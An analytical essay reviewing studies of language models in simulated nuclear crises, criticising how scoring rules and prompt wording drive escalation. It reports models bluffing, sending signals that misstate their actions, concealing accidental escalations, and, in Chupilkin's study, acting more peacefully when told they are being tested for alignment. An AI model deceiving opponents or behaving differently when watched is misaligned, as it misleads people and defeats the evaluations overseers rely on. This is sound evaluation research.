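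The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each step had a numerical value that the models couldn't see. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the higher step gained territory. A lead of five points won the game. Nuclear steps carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed the action further up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

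| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Signals that matched actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 50% |

(The wins and losses leave out games between copies of the same model.)

At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons. Three times, a side launched a full-scale nuclear attack. Gemini chose to do so once, and accidents escalated two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into full-scale attacks. The ladder included eight kinds of concession, the mildest purely symbolic, but no model ever chose one, even when close to defeat.

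The models bluffed in different ways. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. Gemini sometimes did more than it had announced and sometimes less, and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Claude wrote about credibility most often, roughly nine times a game, compared with seven for Gemini and four for GPT-5.2.

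In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained. Its opponents came to predict this restraint, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used or threatened nuclear weapons at a high level every time and won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of its wins came in games with a deadline.

### Seven turns between two copies of Claude

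In the short game that Claude played against itself, A was a rising power and B the established leader. A was told that failure would confirm its subordination, and B was told that backing down would bring challenges from all over the world.

On the first turn A wrote that it had to press its advantage because the opportunity might not come again. B opened with what it called a moderate move. A gained a little at first, and on turn 2 it wrote that it had to keep up the momentum, but B's larger army then began to give B the advantage. The game reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4, and by turn 5 A was 3.95 points behind and close to losing. A reasoned that it could not win with conventional forces alone. On the same turn one of the two copies chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. On turn 6 one of them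 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks", then threatened the enemy's cities anyway. On turn 7 A threatened B's cities, while B threatened only A's military forces. Because A had chosen a much higher step on the ladder, it gained almost nine points of territory from its low point and won.

This looks like a war caused by a commitment problem. Payne finds arguments for acting before the balance shifts in every game of this type and counts them as support for theories of rising and declining powers. But the models had been told that power was shifting and that this was their moment. Japan's leaders in 1941 worked out from their own oil figures that waiting would weaken them, which is much better evidence that the theory describes how governments think. The models have probably learned from the strategic literature, as Payne notes, so when one writes like Schelling, it may be repeating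 the theory rather than independently supporting it.

A's final threat also didn't work as threats are supposed to, because B never gave way. The program transferred the territory because A's step was higher, and would have done so whatever B believed.

Credibility alone can't explain why Claude's two copies escalated quickly. Payne suggests they did so because each found the other's threats credible, but the copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game was the calmest of all.

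### A bluff that was not a bluff

One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is closer to a problem of private information, because it depended on how far GPT-5.2 was willing to go. Under the scenario, the loser's government would be destroyed, and the players had 20 turns. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack, and Gemini concluded that it was bluffing. On turn 19, GPT-5.2, which was losing, announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. An accident then turned it into an all-out nuclear attack.

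Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. A simpler explanation is that its incentives changed. Restraint can benefit a player while there are later turns in which the other side might return it, but not when the game is about to end. Gemini also had information about the deadline, but it made the mistake of predicting from GPT-5.2's past restraint when the reason for that restraint had gone. A government could make the same mistake by assuming that a rival that has always backed down will do so again.

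The signals in these games are a poor test of whether states can communicate resolve. According to Payne, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so GPT-5.2's accurate announcement on turn 19 came too late to warn its opponent. Players also gave up nothing by sending a signal. Opponents de-escalated after only 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats, which fits Fearon's argument that such signals should change little. But we can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they hadn't been threatened.

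Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Payne suggests that the models may have preferred ambiguity or may have been poor at communicating. Silence could also be sensible, since the opponent would have little reason to believe that an escalation was an accident.

### How the rules reward escalation

The scoring makes the absence of concessions less surprising. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so a side that conceded territory got nothing in return, and the two sides had almost nothing to save by making peace. Fighting wore down their armies and arsenals, but the score did not count dead citizens or ruined cities. The starting puzzle of bargaining theory, why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off, therefore hardly arises in this game.

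Another rule rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat against cities had a value of 850, but it counted as only 350 until one side had carried out a nuclear strike. If the opponent was fighting an all-out conventional war, with a value of 100, the threat put a player 250 ahead before any nuclear use and 750 ahead afterwards. The larger lead was worth three times as much territory. The models couldn't see these values, but they saw how much territory changed hands after each turn.

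Some of the wording pushed in the same direction. The prompt for one scenario with a deadline included the claim that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Another included an instruction to consider all options, in a sentence that also mentioned the nuclear taboo. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the change in GPT-5.2 can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Isolating the effect of time pressure would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

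A related criticism is that the Cold War setting steered the models. Payne replies that all three had the same setting and behaved very differently. This is good evidence of real differences between the models, but it doesn't show how much the rules raised escalation in all three.

### What the 95% figure means

The near-universal use of nuclear weapons led to headlines such as Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The figure is easy to misread for two reasons.

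Payne counts any action at or above the level of a tactical strike. Two of the steps above that level are threats to destroy cities, which a side could make without having fired anything.

The figure also counts whole games rather than individual choices. Of about 650 choices in Payne's data, only 28 were at the level of a tactical strike and were followed by a later turn. Even if every final move had also been at that level, the share would be only about 11%. An average game involved about 31 choices, so if each had a 7% chance of reaching that level, about nine games in ten would include at least one such choice.

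This helps to reconcile Payne's tournament with the much lower rates of nuclear use found by Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and Scale AI. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios involving real nuclear powers and 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the countries and wording and ran every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to the crisis scenarios, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. A 2% chance per choice would still lead to nuclear use in nearly half of games the length of Payne's.

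### One model in three designs

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which posed a much starker choice. Touchent asked nine models to make the last move in a contest with another country over a resource. Only the models' country had nuclear weapons. A launch would win at once, with no retaliation, and the prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win.

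GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the language and the state of the contest. It did so even when its side was so far ahead that it would have won without launching. The same model almost never used nuclear weapons in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, and it never deliberately chose an all-out nuclear attack in Payne's tournament.

These differences make sense if the model is responding to the incentives in each prompt. Touchent's prompt ruled out retaliation and left out every downside of killing people. We can therefore infer little about a model from its rate of nuclear use unless we also know what payoff the design gave a nuclear attack. It would be equally wrong to call GPT-5.2 safe based on the benchmark or reckless based on Touchent's game.

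### Wording, language and training

Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs when its side was already winning. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all analysis in English, and was 37% when the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese.

Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus on victims and that models pick up these associations in training. The Japanese reasoning did mention moral consequences that weren't in the prompt. But French prompts also cut this model's launches to zero when it was already winning, and France has no comparable history of nuclear attack. Five of the nine models launched nearly as often in Japanese as in English. Training texts probably matter, but the experiment can't show which ones. A model from the Claude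 family also translated the prompts.

Jensen and colleagues tested wording more systematically by adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option. One version of these sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and attacks by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The choice of country had a larger effect. Across all models, that share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This could reflect real differences in nuclear policy or a stereotype, and a government would need to know which it was if it used a model to predict what North Korea would do.

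They also criticise earlier studies for inventing countries, ignoring nuclear questions other than escalation and failing to check whether a model gives the same answer twice. In their own benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model advising a leader could therefore push them towards or away from a nuclear threat by chance. This inconsistency is also a reason for caution about Payne's individual games, which might have ended differently if rerun.

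Newer models are sensitive to wording too. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The average was about 21. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model became less willing. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties became the most important for 12.

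A model that behaves more peacefully when told about a test may be more warlike in use than its test results suggest. The sentence telling the models about the test was unusually blunt, though, and crisis simulations don't normally include one. Chupilkin's question also left out the other government, which might have conceded, and let the models answer only with how strongly they favored fighting.

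### Whether models play as people do

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to state the team's decision. The simulated discussions had little give and take, and the models did not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds on their choices. A government that replaced experts with models would therefore lose some of the disagreement that makes a wargame useful.

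*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with business students in four simulations, on subjects that included Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so the models did no better in the second round than random guessing, which would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

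Solopova and colleagues think the models updated their strategies differently from people as the crises became more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the procedures differed. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but under the published prompt each model had to choose for both rounds in a single answer. The models may have diverged because they were planning for a second round without knowing the results of the first. Only one group of students made each decision, so we also don't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

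The models in this study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, while related models in Payne's tournament wrote about dominance and resolve. The tone seems to depend on the task, which might influence people just as easily. Payne's tournament had no human players, and experts might also have escalated if they saw that the higher step on the escalation ladder always won territory.
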